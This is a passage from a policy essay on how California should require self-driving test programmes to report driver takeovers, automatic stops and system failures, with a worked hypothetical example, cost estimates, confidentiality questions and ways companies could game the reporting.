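| Instructions to drivers | When they should take over, any rewards or penalties, and the date of any change | A memo looks like an engineering improvement |
| Miles | Distance by road type, weather and time of day | Harder roads look like worse software |
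| Software version | The version for every event and every mile | An average hides a bad update |
| Simulated outcome | The definition of harm, and the number of harmful outcomes under several assumptions | Readers can't tell necessary takeovers from precautionary ones |
| Missed interventions | The number found, and how the company looked for them | Inattentive drivers make the car look better |
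| Harm from stops | Falls, rear-end collisions and blocked emergency vehicles | Needless stops appear to cost nothing |

California already collects part of this. The department can work out the type of road from the coordinates of each system failure, but the mileage report isn't broken down by road type, so nobody can calculate a failure rate for city streets. Companies state the software version when they register a test vehicle, but not with each event. The failure report also omits the vehicle's identification number, which the other two event reports include, so ten failures in one badly aligned car will look the same as ten failures in ten cars.

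As argued earlier, the company should also report the total number of interventions before sorting them.

Pony.ai's crash in October 2021 shows why companies should report automatic stops and shutdowns alongside driver takeovers. According to the Assembly committee, a harmless rounding discrepancy triggered a software check meant to protect against errors in the car's location. The check shut the system down, causing the car to hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. If a driver had caught the car in time, a report that gave only the total number of takeovers would not have shown that a false alarm had shut down the system.

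### The report for an invented programme

Suppose a company tests for six months with safety drivers and changes its software halfway through. At the same time, it moves some of its driving from freeways to the city and tells its safety drivers to be more cautious. It defines harm as any contact, or passing within a metre of a pedestrian or cyclist. It simulates every takeover three times, assuming in turn that other road users react quickly, typically and slowly. The table gives the results for typical reactions, with those for quick and slow reactions in brackets.

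| | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to drivers | Take over when harm seems likely | Take over at the first doubt |
| City miles | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Freeway miles | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| City takeovers | 160 | 300 |
| Freeway takeovers | 12 | 10 |
| City takeovers that prevented harm in simulation | 16 (12 to 24) | 9 (6 to 15) |
| Freeway takeovers that prevented harm in simulation | 1 (1 to 1) | 1 (1 to 1) |
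| Missed interventions found in city driving logs | 3 | 2 |
| Hard stops by car or driver | 20 | 45 |
| Injuries from hard stops | 0 | 1 |
| System failures reported to California | 9 | 12 |

A journalist with only the totals would conclude that the software had become much worse, because miles per takeover fell from 1,163 (200,000 ÷ 172) to 645 (200,000 ÷ 310). The decline would look smaller under California's count, in which system failures rose from 9 to 12 over the same distance. That increase could easily be chance.

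The full report shows that the shift to city driving accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase in the takeover rate. If version 8 had driven the same mix of city and freeway miles as version 7, it would have averaged about 930 miles per takeover.

In the city, necessary takeovers fell from one every 5,000 miles to one every 13,300. If the two versions were equally good, there would be only about a 1% chance of version 8 having so few. The rate also falls under the other assumptions, by 67% if other road users react quickly and by 58% if they react slowly. Although the exact number of necessary takeovers is uncertain, the rate clearly fell, as long as the company used the same simulator for both versions.

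Greater caution among the drivers probably doesn't explain this fall, since it should lead them to catch more dangers and so make more necessary takeovers. But they also took over earlier, so the replay has to run long enough for a danger to develop. Inattention is the more serious possibility, because drivers who miss dangers also make fewer necessary takeovers. However, the company found only two missed interventions with version 8, compared with three in two-thirds as many miles with version 7. Unless its search overlooked many more with version 8, the software improved or the new city streets were easier than the old ones. A finer breakdown of the city miles would help show which.

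Adding the missed interventions gives a rough estimate of how the cars would have done without drivers. Version 7 met an unresolved danger about every 4,200 city miles (80,000 ÷ 19), and version 8 about every 10,900 (120,000 ÷ 11). These figures are probably too favourable, because the search can't find dangers that the sensors didn't record and nobody aboard noticed. Even so, they show that version 8 is not ready to drive in the city without supervision.

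The report supports no conclusion about freeways. With one necessary takeover in 80,000 miles, version 8's true average could be anywhere from about 14,000 to 3.2 million miles per necessary takeover. The injury also needs investigation, but one injury in 45 hard stops, compared with none in the older version's 20, doesn't show that the newer version's stops were more dangerous.

A reader can use these figures to rank the company against another only if both use the same definition of harm and an auditor has run some of both companies' events through the same simulator. The report is most useful for following one programme over time.

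### What would it cost?

Waymo told the department that the proposed rules would cost it tens of millions of dollars over two years and millions more each year afterwards. It named the main causes as the expanded disengagement reports and the reports on braking, immobilizations and system failures. The estimate also covered permits for individual remote assistants and yearly permit renewals. The department later dropped the disengagement reports, the remote assistant permits and the yearly renewals, so the adopted rules should cost less.

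For a large company, the estimated cost is small per mile. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, or about 416 million in two years, so even $50 million over that period would come to about 12 cents a mile. A start-up with seven cars can't spread the cost over as many miles, but it also has far fewer events to report.

Much of the minimum report could come from data that test vehicles already record, such as the mode of operation, location and software version. Written explanations take more work, which the department recognised when it dropped a requirement to describe every cause of each braking event and kept only details that software can extract.

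Simulation would be the most expensive part of reporting for a company with tens of thousands of disengagements. Such a company could simulate only the events that show signs of danger and a random sample of the rest. A small company could skip statistics and submit a full account of each serious takeover, since a regulator can learn more from ten well-described events than from a rate calculated from them.

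### What should stay secret?

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details from competitors. Waymo warned that disclosing confidential business information could cause significant harm, including misuse by foreign entities. Camera footage and planned paths might reveal how its software works, and a map of every failure might show where the company intends to expand.

None of this justifies hiding the totals, since a competitor learns little about an algorithm from the number of necessary takeovers on city streets. The department could publish counts, mileage, definitions and a summary of the instructions to drivers, and keep the sensor data for its own staff and auditors. It already plans to let outside experts review companies' safety cases (structured arguments that their vehicles are acceptably safe) under confidentiality agreements. To protect privacy, it also requires manufacturers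 of privately owned automated cars to report system failures and immobilizations, but not the date, place or vehicle number.

### How would companies game it?

A company has reasons to want low intervention numbers. When it applies for a driverless testing permit, it must report its system failures from the preceding year. To lower its numbers, it could record a failure as a precautionary takeover, assume quicker reactions in its simulator, or have a remote assistant move a stranded car before anyone needs to fetch it. Several of these choices would be hard to distinguish from honest judgement.

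Companies could also game a reporting threshold. If a company limited its cars to braking at 4.9 m/s², it would never have to report hard braking. But its cars would be more dangerous, because stopping from 45 mph would take 41 metres instead of the 29 needed at 7 m/s². Waymo wanted the threshold raised to 8 m/s², but the department refused because this would exclude many safety-relevant conflicts. The department was right. The test car in Tempe could brake at only about 9 m/s² at full force, so a threshold of 8 would capture little besides the hardest stops.

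The best protection against false classification is to make it easy to discover. If companies must submit every intervention, an auditor can pick some at random, including those labelled precautionary, and ask for the recordings. The present rules let the department request data about any system failure, but it can hardly ask about a takeover it doesn't know happened. An auditor should also compare a sample of the cars' logs with the list, because a company might leave events out. The department should punish companies for missing or misclassified events rather than for high totals, because punishing high totals would give companies a reason to discourage their drivers from taking over.

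Reports from outside the company are another check. Since July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice when an automated vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. But after a traffic stop, the officer may leave the notice in the vehicle, and the Assembly committee points out that officers have no clear way to confirm that the company forwarded it. Sending a copy directly to the department, as officers must already do when they issue a notice without stopping the vehicle, would solve this problem at almost no cost.

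Publishing the total number of interventions would bring back some of the pressure on drivers that the new rules removed, because a company could still look bad for having careful drivers. The pressure should be weaker, since the same report would show how few of those takeovers were necessary and what the drivers had been told to do. If it were still a problem, the department could collect the totals confidentially and publish only the audited results. That would be worse for the public than full publication, but much better than the present arrangement, in which the department doesn't receive the totals.
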